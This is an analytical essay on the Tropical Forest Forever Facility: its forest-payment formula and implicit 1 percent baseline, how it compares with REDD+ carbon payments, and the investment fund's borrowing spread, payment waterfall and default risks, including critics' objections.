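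A government can correct for this kind of bias by checking a random sample of points against more detailed images, and FAO runs such data collection campaigns with countries. The sample has to be large because clearing is rare. With simple random sampling, estimating a loss rate of 0.25 percent to within 0.05 percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes about 38,000 points. Concentrating the points where the map already shows change would reduce that number.

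Near the 0.5 percent limit, the same error could cost a country its entire payment. With a measured loss rate of 0.47 percent and no fires, the country with 100 million hectares would receive $144 million. If the map instead overstated the loss by 0.05 percentage points in each of the three years, the average would be 0.52 percent and the country would receive nothing.

Changing the monitoring system could have a similar effect. A country might join with a loss rate of 0.2 percent on its own data, fail a later assessment and then have its rate measured at 0.4 percent on outside data. It would exceed its permitted rate even though it was not clearing forest any faster. The board could avoid this by recalculating the country's starting rate from the new data, if the Operations Manual allows it.

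### When clearing moves elsewhere

The formula covers clearing that moves from one eligible forest to another within a country, because both count towards the national total. It does not cover clearing that moves into other kinds of forest, such as the Cerrado. The designers call this "incompleteness risk" and would respond by suspending payments.

If ineligible forest covers more than 10 percent of a country's territory, the government must map its boundaries, according to the United Nations note. Inesc reports that countries would have to monitor at least 90 percent of their ineligible forest and report changes in its cover. If clearing there passed a numerical trigger, the board would examine the case and decide whether to suspend the payment temporarily. The Operations Manual is to set the trigger. Plant-for-the-Planet welcomed the rule when it appeared in August 2025 but noted that details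 were missing.

A suspension would be a much blunter penalty than the deforestation discount. A country automatically loses $400 for each eligible hectare cleared, but it loses nothing for cleared Cerrado woodland until the trigger is reached. It could then lose its whole payment, which was $306 million in the earlier example. A board would decide on suspensions, and forest countries are meant to hold half its seats. They might hesitate to punish another member for something they could be accused of themselves.

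The board would also have to decide how much clearing in these forests is normal before it could call a rise unusual. If it used the average of past years, a country that had cleared a lot of its savanna could clear more before the board called it unusual than a country that had protected its savanna.

The rule has gaps even if the board enforces it strictly. It applies to forests, so ploughing up a natural grassland with few trees would probably not count. It also penalizes each country only for clearing within its own borders. If a soy grower moved from one participating country to another, the second would lose $400 or more for each hectare of eligible forest the grower cleared there. If the grower moved to a country that had not joined, or had already lost its whole payment, neither government would lose anything.

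## Paying for forest that stands instead of emissions avoided

A board must decide how much savanna clearing is normal before it can suspend payments because clearing looks unusually high. REDD+ programmes have to make a similar judgment before every payment, because they pay for the gap between a country's emissions and its baseline. The Facility would mostly avoid this by paying for the hectares of forest still standing at the end of the year. A country can receive very different sums under the two methods for the same conduct.

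### One country under both designs

Suppose the country with 100 million hectares of eligible forest has been clearing 300,000 hectares a year. Its government cuts clearing to 200,000 hectares in year 1, holds it there for five years and then stops it.

The Government of Brazil's 2024 note counts 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each hectare of forest lost. *Financing Forests* (Aquino and Espejo, 2025) assumes that a carbon credit, which represents one tonne kept out of the air, sells for $15. On these figures, buyers would pay $3,000 for each hectare spared.

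The baseline follows the rules of ART-TREES, the main independent standard for REDD+ programmes that cover a whole country or province. According to the February 2025 edition of *Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)*, the baseline is reset every five years to the emissions of the previous five and can never rise.

The table leaves out fires, inflation, three-year averaging and the slight shrinkage of the forest in the first five years.

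| Years | Cleared per year | Baseline | Payment for reductions, per year | Forest payment from the Facility, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 200,000 ha | 300,000 ha | $300 million | $320 million |
| 6 to 10 | 0 | 200,000 ha | $600 million | $400 million |
| 11 onwards | 0 | 0 | $0 | $400 million |

Over the first ten years, the carbon buyers pay $4.5 billion and the Facility pays $3.6 billion. Then the baseline reaches zero and the carbon payments stop, so the Facility's total overtakes theirs in year 13 and keeps growing. The country could still sell credits for forest that grows back, but according to the February 2025 note, this income also runs out, since no country can plant more trees every year forever.

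The Facility pays less for the first cut than the table suggests. If the government had gone on clearing 300,000 hectares, the Facility would have paid $280 million anyway, so the cut to 200,000 adds only $40 million a year. The carbon buyers pay $300 million for the same cut. A country that clears a lot of forest earns far more from carbon while it is reducing its clearing.

The total a country earns from carbon payments doesn't depend on how fast it cuts clearing. In each period buyers pay for the drop from one baseline to the next, and the drops add up to the starting baseline, so the total is 300,000 hectares × $3,000 × 5 years = $4.5 billion. A government that stopped all clearing in year 1 would get the same amount sooner. At a constant price, the starting baseline sets the most a country can ever earn from avoided clearing.

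### The case for the Facility's design

Because payments depend on the baseline, governments have a strong incentive to seek a high one. If the years used for the average included some with unusually heavy deforestation, and the baseline came out at 400,000 hectares instead of 300,000, the country's total would rise to $6 billion even though it saved no more forest. Under the UN framework, countries draw up their own reference levels, which outside experts then assess. Aquino and Espejo say that the baselines of large government-run programmes are "extremely conservative". But according to *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility and Its Role in International Forest Finance* (2026), from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), flaws in monitoring and method, including weak additionality, have damaged trust in forest carbon projects.

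Under the Facility, payments don't depend on a forecast that a government could inflate. A government that passed off a million hectares of scrub as forest would gain only $4 million a year, or $4 a hectare. Hiding clearing would gain it $400 a hectare, compared with $3,000 in the carbon scheme. Both designs need accurate satellite data, but the carbon scheme also needs an unbiased forecast.

The baseline also hurts countries that protected their forests early. A neighbour with the same 100 million hectares that has always cleared only 20,000 a year could earn $300 million in total from carbon payments, a fifteenth of what the first country could earn if it stopped clearing forest. The Facility would pay the neighbour $392 million every year.

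The neighbour could also clear more forest for a few years before applying for credits, to get a higher baseline. The consultants Ender and Zakreski warn of this incentive in a report on such forests published by the Nature Conservancy.

REDD+ partly addresses this problem, because some standards also credit a few heavily forested countries for keeping clearing low when it would otherwise have risen. Aquino and Espejo cite Guyana as an example. But these credits require an even harder guess, because someone has to forecast clearing that has never happened. According to the February 2025 note, there is no widely accepted way to do this, which has made the credits controversial, especially when companies use them to offset their own emissions. The note identifies Gabon and Costa Rica as places where the Facility could fill the gap.

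Garo Batmanian, who heads the Brazilian Forest Service and represented the environment ministry in the design work, is most concerned about countries that succeed in ending deforestation. He told Dialogue Earth that they would drop out of REDD+ payments because they would have no more emissions to cut. He says the Facility is for countries "already controlling their levels of deforestation, but still need to invest" to keep their forests. Such countries still have to pay rangers and satellite analysts.

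If the first country's government let farmers clear 100,000 hectares again in year 11, the country would have no new carbon income to lose, though it might forfeit some of the credits that the standard holds in reserve against such reversals. The Facility would cut its payment by $40 million that year and every year the clearing continued.

The Facility has no such reserve, so the country would keep all its earlier payments. Harstad counts this as a weakness, since each payment reflects only recent clearing and forest conserved in 2025 may be gone a few years later. The problem is smaller here than in a carbon market, where someone who buys a credit to offset a flight needs the tree to stand for as long as the flight's carbon dioxide stays in the air. The Facility's $4 is more like a year's rent, which the country has earned once the year is over.

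### What a spared hectare costs

Under this design, most of the money goes to forest nobody was about to clear. The Joint Research Centre's figures in the February 2025 note allow a rough estimate of what it costs to spare a hectare. By those figures, the developing world has about 1.08 billion hectares of eligible forest, and clearing averaged about 3.4 million hectares a year from 2019 to 2022. If every country joins, the fund can pay the full $4, there are no fires and the 100-to-1 discount applies throughout, the cost of a spared hectare depends on how far the payments reduce clearing.

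| Fall in clearing | Hectares spared per year | Total forest payments per year | Payments per hectare spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $2.96 billion | nothing spared |
| 10% | 340,000 | $3.10 billion | $9,100 |
| 25% | 850,000 | $3.30 billion | $3,900 |
| 50% | 1.7 million | $3.64 billion | $2,100 |
| 100% | 3.4 million | $4.32 billion | $1,300 |

The first row matters most. If no government changed anything, the Facility would pay out $2.96 billion a year, more than two-thirds of what it would pay if clearing stopped everywhere.

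The Facility spares forest more cheaply than carbon credits at $3,000 a hectare only if it reduces clearing by about a third or more. This assumes that every credited hectare would otherwise have been cleared. If half the credits came from inflated baselines, each hectare actually spared would cost $6,000 in the carbon market, and the Facility would only have to reduce clearing by about 15 percent to match that cost.

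The estimate probably makes the Facility look better than it would be, because the payments would do little to slow clearing in countries above the 0.5 percent limit, where a good deal of the clearing happens. Fires would bias the estimate in the opposite direction by lowering the payments. The forest payments also differ from the cost to sponsor governments, which are supposed to get their loans back with interest.

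The cost per hectare spared varies widely between countries, which the averages don't show. If the first country went from clearing 300,000 hectares to none, its $400 million would come to about $1,300 per hectare spared. If the neighbour stopped clearing its last 20,000 hectares, the same payment would come to $20,000 per hectare. Paying countries that protected their forests early makes the scheme fair to them, but that money spares the least forest.

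Brazilian officials reply that this is the wrong measure. "What the TFFF seeks is for the world to remunerate part of these services," Aquino said in a statement quoted by Carbon Brief, referring to services such as rain and carbon storage that forests provide. In their paper, Aquino and Espejo write that forest countries still bear conservation costs after clearing is under control. They say the Facility does not require additionality because it is meant to pay for all eligible forest. They also cite research suggesting that effects other than carbon add as much as 50 percent to tropical forests' contribution to global cooling, which a payment per tonne of carbon would not cover.

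This works as an argument about fairness. If Gabon has kept its forest at some cost to itself and the rest of the world has benefited, it is reasonable for the world to pay it something. It is weaker as an argument about how to save the most forest with a limited sum, because paying for forest that would have stood anyway is a gift. A sponsor that cares only about saving forest should judge the Facility by the table above, while one that also thinks it owes the forest countries something can accept a much higher cost per hectare.

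The second reply, which I find more persuasive on the sponsor's own terms, is that forest that is safe today may not be safe in ten years. The February 2025 note forecasts rising emissions in countries that have a lot of forest and little clearing. Suppose a new road would have increased the neighbour's clearing from 20,000 hectares a year to 150,000, but its government prevented the increase to avoid losing $52 million a year. The Facility would have paid $392 million and spared 130,000 hectares, at about $3,000 each, the same as the carbon price. But nobody could tell afterwards whether the road would have caused the extra clearing.

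### The baseline inside the formula

The Facility's formula has a baseline after all, and a little algebra brings it out. Let F be a country's standing forest in hectares and D the hectares it cleared that year. Leaving out fire, the payment in the lower band is:

4 × (F − 100D) = 4F − 400D = 400 × (0.01F − D)

Like a payment for reductions, the expression on the right multiplies a price by the gap between a baseline and actual clearing. The price is $400 a hectare and the baseline is 1 percent of the country's forest. For the country with 100 million hectares, the baseline is 1 million hectares a year. If it clears 200,000, the gap is 800,000 hectares and the payment is $320 million, as in the first table. A burned hectare counts as 0.35 of a cleared one.

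The February 2025 note lists the previous year's forest cover as the Facility's benchmark for results. Satellites measure the year's loss against that figure. A country can lose some forest and still get paid, but the loss must be less than 1 percent.

In the upper band, the benchmark depends on how the 200 rate is interpreted, which is unsettled. If the rate applies to every cleared hectare, the payment is 800 × (0.005F − D), or $800 for each hectare by which clearing falls below a benchmark of 0.5 percent. If it applies only to clearing above 0.3 percent, the price is still $800 per hectare, but the benchmark is 0.65 percent.

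In a carbon market, 1 percent would be a greatly inflated baseline, because actual clearing averaged 0.31 percent, according to the Joint Research Centre. The eligible forests together would have a baseline of 10.8 million hectares a year, against 3.4 million cleared, so the Facility would pay for 7.4 million hectares of "reductions" even if governments did nothing new. At $400 a hectare, that is the $2.96 billion in the first row of the cost table.

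The designers have removed the argument over each country's baseline. In 2024 the Government of Brazil promised a single formula for all countries, and every country gets the same 1 percent benchmark, however accessible its forest is. A government cannot raise its benchmark by clearing more forest beforehand, and it does not lose the benchmark by protecting its forest well. Its past still matters because its loss rate on joining sets a ceiling, but that ceiling affects only whether the country is paid, not how much.

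The uniform rule ignores how much pressure a forest is under. It also moves the negotiation to the board, where every forest country would gain from a smaller deduction. Lowering the deduction from 100 hectares to 80 would raise every country's baseline from 1 percent to 1.25 percent, though it would look like only a milder penalty.

By the same algebra, the yearly rate per hectare equals the deduction per cleared hectare multiplied by the benchmark, so $4 is 1 percent of $400. Tasso Azevedo, one of the architects of the original idea, told Dialogue Earth that an early proposal set the deduction at $3,000, more than almost any crop would earn. Keeping a 1 percent benchmark with that deduction would require a rate of $30 a hectare, or about $32 billion a year before deductions. If the rate stayed at $4, the benchmark would fall to 0.13 percent, and a country with average losses would get nothing.

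The board could also keep the $400 deterrent and spend much less. At a rate of $2 and a deduction of 200 hectares, clearing one more hectare would still cost a government $400 that year, but the benchmark would be 0.5 percent. At present rates of clearing, total payments would drop from $2.96 billion to about $800 million. Countries that had protected their forests would lose half their payment, and one losing 0.3 percent a year would receive $80 million instead of $280 million, which might be too little to persuade it to join. Choosing the benchmark therefore means deciding how much to pay for forest that is not under threat. An AI agreement that paid for restraint would have to make the same kind of decision.

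### Alongside REDD+

In the February 2025 note, Brazil's officials present the Facility as a complement to REDD+. REDD+ would support a country until its clearing was low enough for the Facility to take over. The Facility offers no money for preparation, so it relies on REDD+ for much of that work. More than 60 countries have reported forest data to the UN climate convention, and many of their monitoring systems could serve both schemes.

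The Facility would also involve less paperwork than REDD+, which requires a national strategy, a reference level and reports on social and environmental safeguards. Selling REDD+ credits also usually means transferring title to the emission reductions. The note suggests that a country with little clearing may decide that its small carbon income isn't worth the trouble and join only the Facility.

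Aquino and Espejo think the world needs both the Facility and REDD+ credits. They cite a UN Environment Programme estimate that protecting tropical forests will take $15.8 billion a year by 2030. A fully funded Facility would supply $4 billion of that and REDD+ credits $4.5 billion, together about 54 percent. Neither amount is assured, and the REDD+ figure assumes that buyers will take 300 million tonnes of credits a year in a market where, according to SWP, low-quality emission reduction credits dominate.

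Official documents disagree on whether a country may collect from both the Facility and REDD+ for the same forest. Aquino and Espejo write that double payment "cannot happen", because REDD+ pays for tonnes and the Facility for hectares. But the February 2025 note says that countries losing up to 0.75 percent of their forest a year might draw on both at once if they met the Facility's conditions. It calls this "double dipping" an opportunity rather than a problem, since forests are short of money and the overlap should be brief. SWP also says that the Facility can pay for areas already covered by REDD+.

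The February note is correct about the money. In years 1 to 5, the country in the first table could collect $300 million from carbon buyers and $320 million from the Facility. For each hectare it spared, it would receive $3,000 from the buyers and avoid a $400 deduction. But double counting, where two buyers claim the same tonne, cannot happen because the Facility issues no credits and its investors acquire no claim on the carbon.

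It is harder to say whether the Facility would make the carbon credits worth less. If its payments had already persuaded a government to stop some clearing, a company that bought credits for that forest would be paying for protection that would have happened anyway, and might use the credits to justify its own emissions.

Officials answer that the Facility's payments would cover only a fraction of what it costs most countries to reduce clearing, so they could not make a whole REDD+ programme redundant. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the same note's claim that the payments would be large enough to compete with the land uses that drive deforestation. The payments may well be too small to replace a REDD+ programme but large enough to cause part of the reduction in clearing, in which case part of the programme's credits would not be additional.

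Their other answer is that REDD+ baselines are revised about every five years, so any reduction caused by the Facility would soon lower the baseline and stop earning credits. This helps less than it seems to, because under ART-TREES rules every lasting cut in clearing earns credits only until the next reset, whatever caused it. The reset therefore ends the good credits along with the doubtful ones and leaves their proportions unchanged. Programmes could subtract an estimate of the Facility's effect from the credits they sell, but to make that estimate they would have to guess what the government would have done without the Facility.

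## How the investment fund is meant to earn the money

The Facility has no carbon credits to sell, so its forest payments depend on the investment fund (TFIF) earning more on its $125 billion than it pays to borrow the money.

### Borrowing at 4.9 percent and lending at 7.6

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. Someone who buys a $1,000 bond paying 7.6 percent gets $76 a year until a fixed date, when the borrower repays the $1,000. The United States can borrow at low interest rates because almost everyone expects it to repay. Governments of poorer countries have to offer higher rates because lenders see a real chance of losing some of their money.

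The February 2025 edition of *Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)*, by Brazilian officials, uses the example of a set of long-term dollar bonds from countries that qualify for development aid. The bonds yielded 7.6 percent and had an average credit rating of BB+, one step below the grade that cautious institutions treat as safe. The document assumes that the fund could borrow at an average of 4.9 percent. On $125 billion, the fund would receive $9.5 billion a year in interest and pay its lenders $6.1 billion. The difference of about $3.4 billion, a spread of 2.7 percentage points, would pay for forests.

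The 4.9 percent is an average of the rates for two kinds of lender. According to WRI, the sponsors would lend their $25 billion for 40 years at about the rate the US Treasury pays. The officials put the yield on their example portfolio at 2.9 points above Treasury bonds, which implies a Treasury rate of about 4.7 percent. For the average to be 4.9 percent, the private buyers of the $100 billion in senior bonds would have to accept about 4.95 percent, only a quarter of a point more than they could get from the US government.

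Senior bondholders might accept so little because the sponsors take losses first. If the fund's assets lost $10 billion, $115 billion would remain to cover the $100 billion owed to senior bondholders. The officials therefore aimed for AAA, the highest rating, on the senior bonds.

Most of the earnings would come from private money. The sponsors' $25 billion alone would earn 2.9 percent, or $725 million a year, and the $100 billion borrowed from private investors would add about $2.65 billion. But borrowing also magnifies losses. A 1 percent fall in the value of the assets would cost the fund $1.25 billion, which is 5 percent of the sponsors' capital, and a 20 percent fall would wipe out all of that capital.

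### The rates in later drafts

The assumed rates have changed with each concept note. Concept Note 3.0, from August 2025, assumed that the fund would earn 8.3 percent and borrow at 5.3 percent, according to *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* by Max Alexander Matthey, a German economist who has published a series of critiques of the scheme. A 3-point spread on $125 billion is $3.75 billion a year. The officials expected $3.4 billion of that to go to forests, which left $350 million a year for costs and provisions. In February they had reached the same $3.4 billion without subtracting any costs.

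Concept Note 3.1, from October 2025, uses less optimistic assumptions. It assumes a yield between 2.47 and 3.25 points above US Treasuries and a payout of $2 billion a year, according to the newsletter reddmonitor (2026) in *Tomorrow's Tropical Forests Forever Facility meeting is shrouded in secrecy*. Matthey calculated that the near-term payout had fallen 41 percent between the two drafts and complained that nobody had acknowledged the drop. Matthey, also quoted by reddmonitor, estimates a payout of $213 million to $738 million a year, or about 50 cents a hectare, and even that assumes a AAA rating and the full $25 billion from sponsors.

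The assumed yields are ordinary market yields. The 7.6 percent was the 2024 yield of a JP Morgan index of emerging-economy bonds, and any investor could have bought similar bonds. It is uncertain how much of that yield would be left after defaults and costs, and at what interest rate the fund could borrow. If the fund had to pay one percentage point more interest on its senior bonds than planned, it would have $1 billion less each year, nearly a third of the money for forests.

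### What $50 billion would earn

The fund will have to start well below $125 billion. Its backers first aim to raise $10 billion of sponsor capital, and commitments stood at about $6.7 billion in May, according to Finance for Biodiversity Foundation's *Inside the TFFF* (2026). If private investors add four dollars for each sponsor dollar, $10 billion would support a $50 billion fund. The table shows what it would produce under three estimates of how much money reaches forests.

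| Estimate | Forest money as a share of assets | Per year on $125 billion | Per year on $50 billion | Per hectare on $50 billion, over one billion hectares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 spread, before costs | 2.7% | $3.4 billion | $1.35 billion | $1.35 |
| October 2025 payout | 1.6% | $2 billion | $800 million | $0.80 |
| Middle of Matthey's range | 0.38% | $475 million | $190 million | $0.19 |

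Running costs would reduce the top row. If they took the same share as in the August 2025 figures, they would come to $140 million and leave $1.21 a hectare. A smaller fund would probably pay a larger share, because a fund of any size needs a board, a secretariat and auditors, and its income also has to cover the Facility's costs.

The payment per hectare would be higher than in the table, because the loss test and the deductions would leave fewer than a billion hectares to pay for. *Tropical Forests Forever* (2026), Matthey's essay for the German Greens' foundation, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, cites an estimate by TFFF Watch that paying the full $4 a hectare would currently cost about $2.7 billion a year, which corresponds to 675 million paid hectares. A $50 billion fund earning $1.35 billion a year could then pay $2 a hectare, half the full rate. On the October 2025 figures, it could pay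 about $1.19.

In July 2026 Innpact, the Luxembourg firm running the search for the fund's bank, described two phases for the fund in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2026). For the first six months to a year, the fund would hold only sponsors' money, mostly in money market funds and term deposits, which are very safe, short-term investments. These would probably earn about what the fund owes its sponsors, or less, leaving little or nothing for forests. The fund would issue bonds only after appointing a permanent manager. Innpact expected the first money from sponsor governments by the end of October 2026, so a forest payment out of the spread is unlikely before late 2027 even if everything goes to plan.

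### Who gets paid first

The fund would spend its income in a fixed order, called the payment waterfall. Its designers told investors in May 2026 that operating costs come first, then payments to lenders (senior bondholders before sponsors), then contributions to reserves. The Facility would receive what is left.

Forest countries would get whatever remains after everyone else is paid, much like a company's shareholders. But unlike shareholders, they couldn't receive more than a fixed amount, about $4 a hectare plus inflation, even in a good year. The fund would keep the excess. In the February 2025 note, Brazil's officials proposed that this excess build up in the forest countries' names, in proportion to their eligible forest. A country would collect its share only if the fund dissolved, and would lose it by leaving earlier.

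In a bad year the forest payment shrinks first. If the assets lost enough value, the fund could also skip the sponsors' interest. The February draft provisionally set the trigger for this at a "leverage limit" of 95 percent, which probably means the senior debt equals 95 percent of the assets' value. With $100 billion of senior bonds, the fund would reach that limit if its assets fell to about $105 billion, a drop of 16 percent. Capital losses would come out of retained earnings first and sponsor capital next. Bondholders would lose money only after both were gone.

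The sponsors also want their $25 billion back. The February plan was to repay it over 30 years starting in year 10, or about $830 million a year. The full payment rate would rise with inflation, but the spread on $125 billion wouldn't. Whether the fund can both repay the sponsors and pay countries the full rate depends on a few tenths of a percentage point in that spread.

Suppose inflation is 2 percent, the full rate costs $2.7 billion at the start, and the fund reinvests whatever it saves. With the February spread and $350 million of costs, the fund would have about $3 billion a year for forests and reserves. By the ninth year, forest payments would exceed its earnings. It would have saved about $1.6 billion when the first repayment to sponsors came due. With the August spread, it would have saved about $7 billion by the end of year ten and would still be adding $700 million a year, which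 nearly covers the repayments.

Both calculations assume that forest clearing continues. If it stopped, paying the full rate would cost more than the fund earned, leaving nothing to save.

### A bad year

One plausible bad scenario is a long calm spell followed by a crisis. In calm years lenders worry less, so emerging economies can borrow at lower rates, and the fund has to replace maturing bonds with ones that pay less. Suppose this has halved the spread to 1.35 points, and then governments that owe 2 percent of the portfolio, or $2.5 billion, stop paying. The table shows how a year's income would then pass down the waterfall.

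| Billions of dollars a year | Ordinary year | Spread halved, 2% in default |
|---|---|---|
| Interest received | 9.50 | 7.66 |
| Operating costs | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Interest to senior bondholders | −4.95 | −4.95 |
| Interest to sponsors | −1.18 | −1.18 |
| Left for reserves and forests | 3.02 | 1.18 |

In the ordinary year, the fund pays forest countries the full rate, which currently costs $2.7 billion, and saves about $320 million. In the bad year, it has $1.18 billion left after paying interest, but it has also lost capital. Creditors of a government in default usually get some of their money back. If the fund recovers half, it has lost $1.25 billion, and replacing that at once would take all of the $1.18 billion. Forest countries would then receive nothing, while bondholders and sponsors would still get all their interest.

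If the fund rebuilt its capital over five years instead, it would set aside $250 million a year and could pay forest countries $930 million, about $1.38 a hectare on 675 million hectares. The board would have to choose between the two schedules, and sponsors would have reason to prefer the faster one because they bear the next loss.

The catch-up payments that the officials propose would come out of later surpluses. Making up for one missed payment of $2.7 billion would take more than eight years at a surplus of $320 million a year, and about four years at $700 million.

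In the stress case above, sponsors would lose at most 5 percent of their capital. A fall in bond prices could cause much larger unrealized losses. If a $1,000 ten-year bond pays $76 a year and new bonds of the same kind start paying $86, the old bond's price drops to about $935. The owner still receives the $76 a year, so a fund that never has to sell can wait for the price to recover. But the officials planned to cut forest payments when the portfolio's market value fell below certain thresholds, even if no borrower had defaulted.

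To see how often this might happen, they priced their example portfolio using about 20 years of market data. Its value would have been below 90 percent of the starting level on 532 of roughly 5,400 trading days. During the financial crisis it would have stayed below 90 percent for 167 days and fallen as low as 58.6 percent. In the Covid shock of 2020 it would have fallen to 74.6 percent according to the note's table, or 79 percent according to its text. In both cases the assets would for a time have been worth less than the senior debt.

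Matthey lists five falls of 18 to 32 percent in the same JP Morgan index, and notes that the period the officials tested leaves out Argentina's default in 2001 and Brazil's near-default in 2002. The largest of the five, 32 percent, came in 2021 and 2022, when the officials' test shows a drop of less than 14 percent. The officials probably measured only changes in the gap between emerging-economy and US rates, whereas the index also fell because US rates rose. The narrower measure is partly fair for this fund, since higher US rates would also reduce the market value of its own long-term debt.

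The fund would issue bonds lasting 10 to 30 years, so bondholders could not demand their money back in a panic. It could therefore probably survive a period like 2020, when prices were low for only a few months. Long-term bonds would protect the fund less in its first years, when it has no reserves, or if it had to replace maturing bonds during a crisis.

The officials also simulated thousands of possible futures and found about a 60 percent chance that the fund would have to reduce a forest payment at some point in its life. Elsewhere in the same document, however, they write that such cuts would happen only in "exceptional circumstances". They expected the cuts to be small, with countries receiving about 98 percent of the full amount on average. The chance that the fund would miss an interest payment to sponsors was between 4 and 11 percent, depending on the portfolio, and the chance that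 sponsors would lose capital was 0.24 to 1.14 percent.

The simulation's results depend on the default rates and correlations fed into it. Matthey emailed the Facility several times to ask for the data and code but did not get them.

### Whether the spread is free money

Matthey's main objection, in an essay for Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, is that the spread exists because borrowers sometimes don't repay. Argentina, Ecuador, Zambia, Sri Lanka and Ghana all defaulted in 2020 or 2022. If anyone could reliably borrow at 5 percent and earn 8, governments could pay for oceans and pandemic preparedness the same way. Germany could borrow at or below zero percent for years after the financial crisis but never tried this approach.

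Supporters reply that a finance ministry can't easily do this, because the borrowing would add to the public debt and look like speculation with taxpayers' money. A separate fund that caps each sponsor's loss avoids the problem. This explains why governments haven't taken advantage of the spread, but not why private investors haven't, since they can buy the same bonds freely. Norway's sovereign wealth fund also keeps its emerging-market holdings to 5 percent.

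The Norwegian government's *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* compares the scheme to Norway's wealth fund, since both invest capital and spend some of the return. However, the wealth fund invests money it owns, while the TFIF would rely on borrowing. The wealth fund's bonds have earned an average of 3.85 percent a year since 1998 and 2.04 percent over the past decade, reddmonitor reports, against the 7 to 8.25 percent the TFIF would need. These figures make the target look less realistic than it is, because the wealth fund's bonds are mostly safe and the decade began with interest rates near zero, but they do show how far the TFIF would have to move into riskier lending.

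The main disagreement is about how much of the spread is left after losses. Investors in risky bonds expect enough interest to cover the average loss from defaults, plus something extra because losses tend to come when the rest of their portfolio is also doing badly. Matthey at one point treats the whole 3-point spread as expected loss, which would mean investors get no extra return for taking the risk. Matthey later estimates a surplus of $213 million to $738 million a year, or about 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the assets, while by the officials' figures it is 1.6 to 2.7 percent. The past 20 years are not enough to settle this because they contained only one very severe crisis.

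If there is a surplus, it comes mostly from the sponsors' willingness to take risk without being paid for it. A private investor putting up the riskiest $25 billion would expect to keep the $3.4 billion, a return of 13.5 percent a year on top of the Treasury rate. The sponsors would accept the Treasury rate and leave the rest for forest payments. Regnskogfondet (2025), the Rainforest Foundation Norway, discusses how large a provision for losses Norway's budget should make, and treats the loan as an investment that does not earn a market return.

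### Diversification and the credit rating

Supporters also argue that a fund spread over dozens of countries can survive a default by any one of them. The February draft would have capped each country at 5 percent of the model portfolio and excluded bonds rated below B−, a grade already well below investment grade. The cap would be $6.25 billion in a $125 billion fund. If one country at the cap defaulted and the fund recovered half, it would lose $3.1 billion, an eighth of the sponsors' capital.

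Smaller losses could put the senior bonds' rating at risk. The officials calculated that these bonds could get AAA if sponsors provided at least 18 percent of the fund, and they planned for 20 percent. A loss of about $3 billion would reduce the sponsors' share to 18 percent. A default by one large borrower could use up that margin if the fund had not yet built any reserves. Contagion, in which investors sell the bonds of similar countries, could then reduce the fund's value further.

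The designers propose reserves as the remedy, and the diversification argument is much stronger once the fund has built them. With $7 billion saved, the fund could absorb two such defaults without touching sponsor capital. Matthey thinks the investments barely make a profit, and so doubts the fund would ever save that much.

No rating agency has published an assessment, though Matthey says a private one exists, according to the Facility's financial Q&A. João Paulo de Resende of Brazil's finance ministry told the *Financial Times* in October 2025 that advisers, the World Bank's treasury and rating agencies had agreed that "at least one version of this can work". This is weaker support than it sounds, because the versions differ in how much they would pay for forests. A fund with more sponsor capital and safer bonds could easily earn a AAA rating but have very little left to pay for forests.

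### Who carries the risk, and who pays the interest

The essay for Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung describes the sponsor capital as taxpayers' money used to insure private creditors for nothing in return. If the fund collapsed early, governments would have spent billions meant for rainforests on compensating investors.

The bondholders would pay for the insurance by accepting a lower rate of interest. They would earn 4.95 percent on money that the fund lends at 7.6 percent. On $100 billion, the difference would provide $2.65 billion a year for forests. In ordinary years, private investors would get only an ordinary return on a safe bond. The criticism is strongest for the early years, when a crash could cost the sponsors their capital before the forests had received much.

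Investors at the Rotterdam meeting in May 2026 raised the idea of development banks guaranteeing some of the losses. This would protect bondholders and might lower the fund's borrowing costs. The risk would still be public, since governments own the development banks. Sponsors could also give guarantees instead of loans, but the fund can't invest a guarantee, so it would have to borrow more from the market.

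Matthey proposes that sponsors lend $50 billion without interest and that the fund invest it at about 5 percent. This would produce $2.5 billion a year, with no private lenders to repay first. The sponsors would pay about $2.35 billion a year in interest on their own borrowing, at a Treasury rate of 4.7 percent. Governments would have to find that money in their budgets every year, which Kenneth Lay's original idea was meant to avoid. Under the present design, they would lend half as much and are promised interest, but they would take on a risk that is harder to see.

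Campaigners raise a different complaint, that poor countries would be paying for the forests themselves. According to an article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, indebted developing countries pay about 8 percent on their bonds, of which 5 goes to investors and 3 to conservation. Global Forest Coalition calls the scheme a false solution, partly because it relies on the debt of the global South.

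A government with $2 billion of its bonds in the fund would pay $152 million a year in interest at 7.6 percent, of which $54 million is the spread. If it had 10 million hectares of eligible forest and lost none, it would get back at most $40 million, while an indebted country with no rainforest would get nothing back.

However, the government would owe the $152 million no matter who held its bonds. The fund would redirect some of that interest from private investors to forests without adding to the bill. It might even reduce the bill, since a new buyer with $125 billion would push up the price of these bonds and make borrowing cheaper for such governments. Cheaper borrowing could also lead them to borrow more. Nicolas Jaquier, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Ninety One, predicted in Sustainable Investor's *TFFF "an Arrow in the Quiver, not a Silver Bullet"* that the fund's demand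 for green bonds would lead to more of them being issued. Jaquier presented this as an advantage, but a critic of developing-country debt would see it as a drawback.

The complaint is valid only on timing. Defaults tend to cluster in crises that also strain forest countries' budgets, so forest payments would fall just when those governments were short of money for rangers.

### What investors want to know

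On 26 May 2026, more than 50 representatives of financial institutions, including BlackRock, PIMCO and the Dutch pension manager APG, attended a meeting on the fund in Rotterdam or online. The Finance for Biodiversity Foundation organised the meeting with the Dutch government, WWF Netherlands and the asset manager Robeco, and published notes on it. The notes are favourable to the scheme, but most of the investors' questions were about the weak points above.

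Investors asked whether the fund's waterfall, the order in which it pays out its income, would leave enough for meaningful forest payments. They also asked what the fund would hold, what kinds of bonds it would issue and how it would cope with a crisis. They stressed that borrowing and administrative costs must stay low and that a strong credit rating was important. In a survey before the event, respondents most often said a good return for the risk would make them more likely to invest. Some did not know whether they would want to invest in structured credit, meaning bonds that rank lenders by who loses first.

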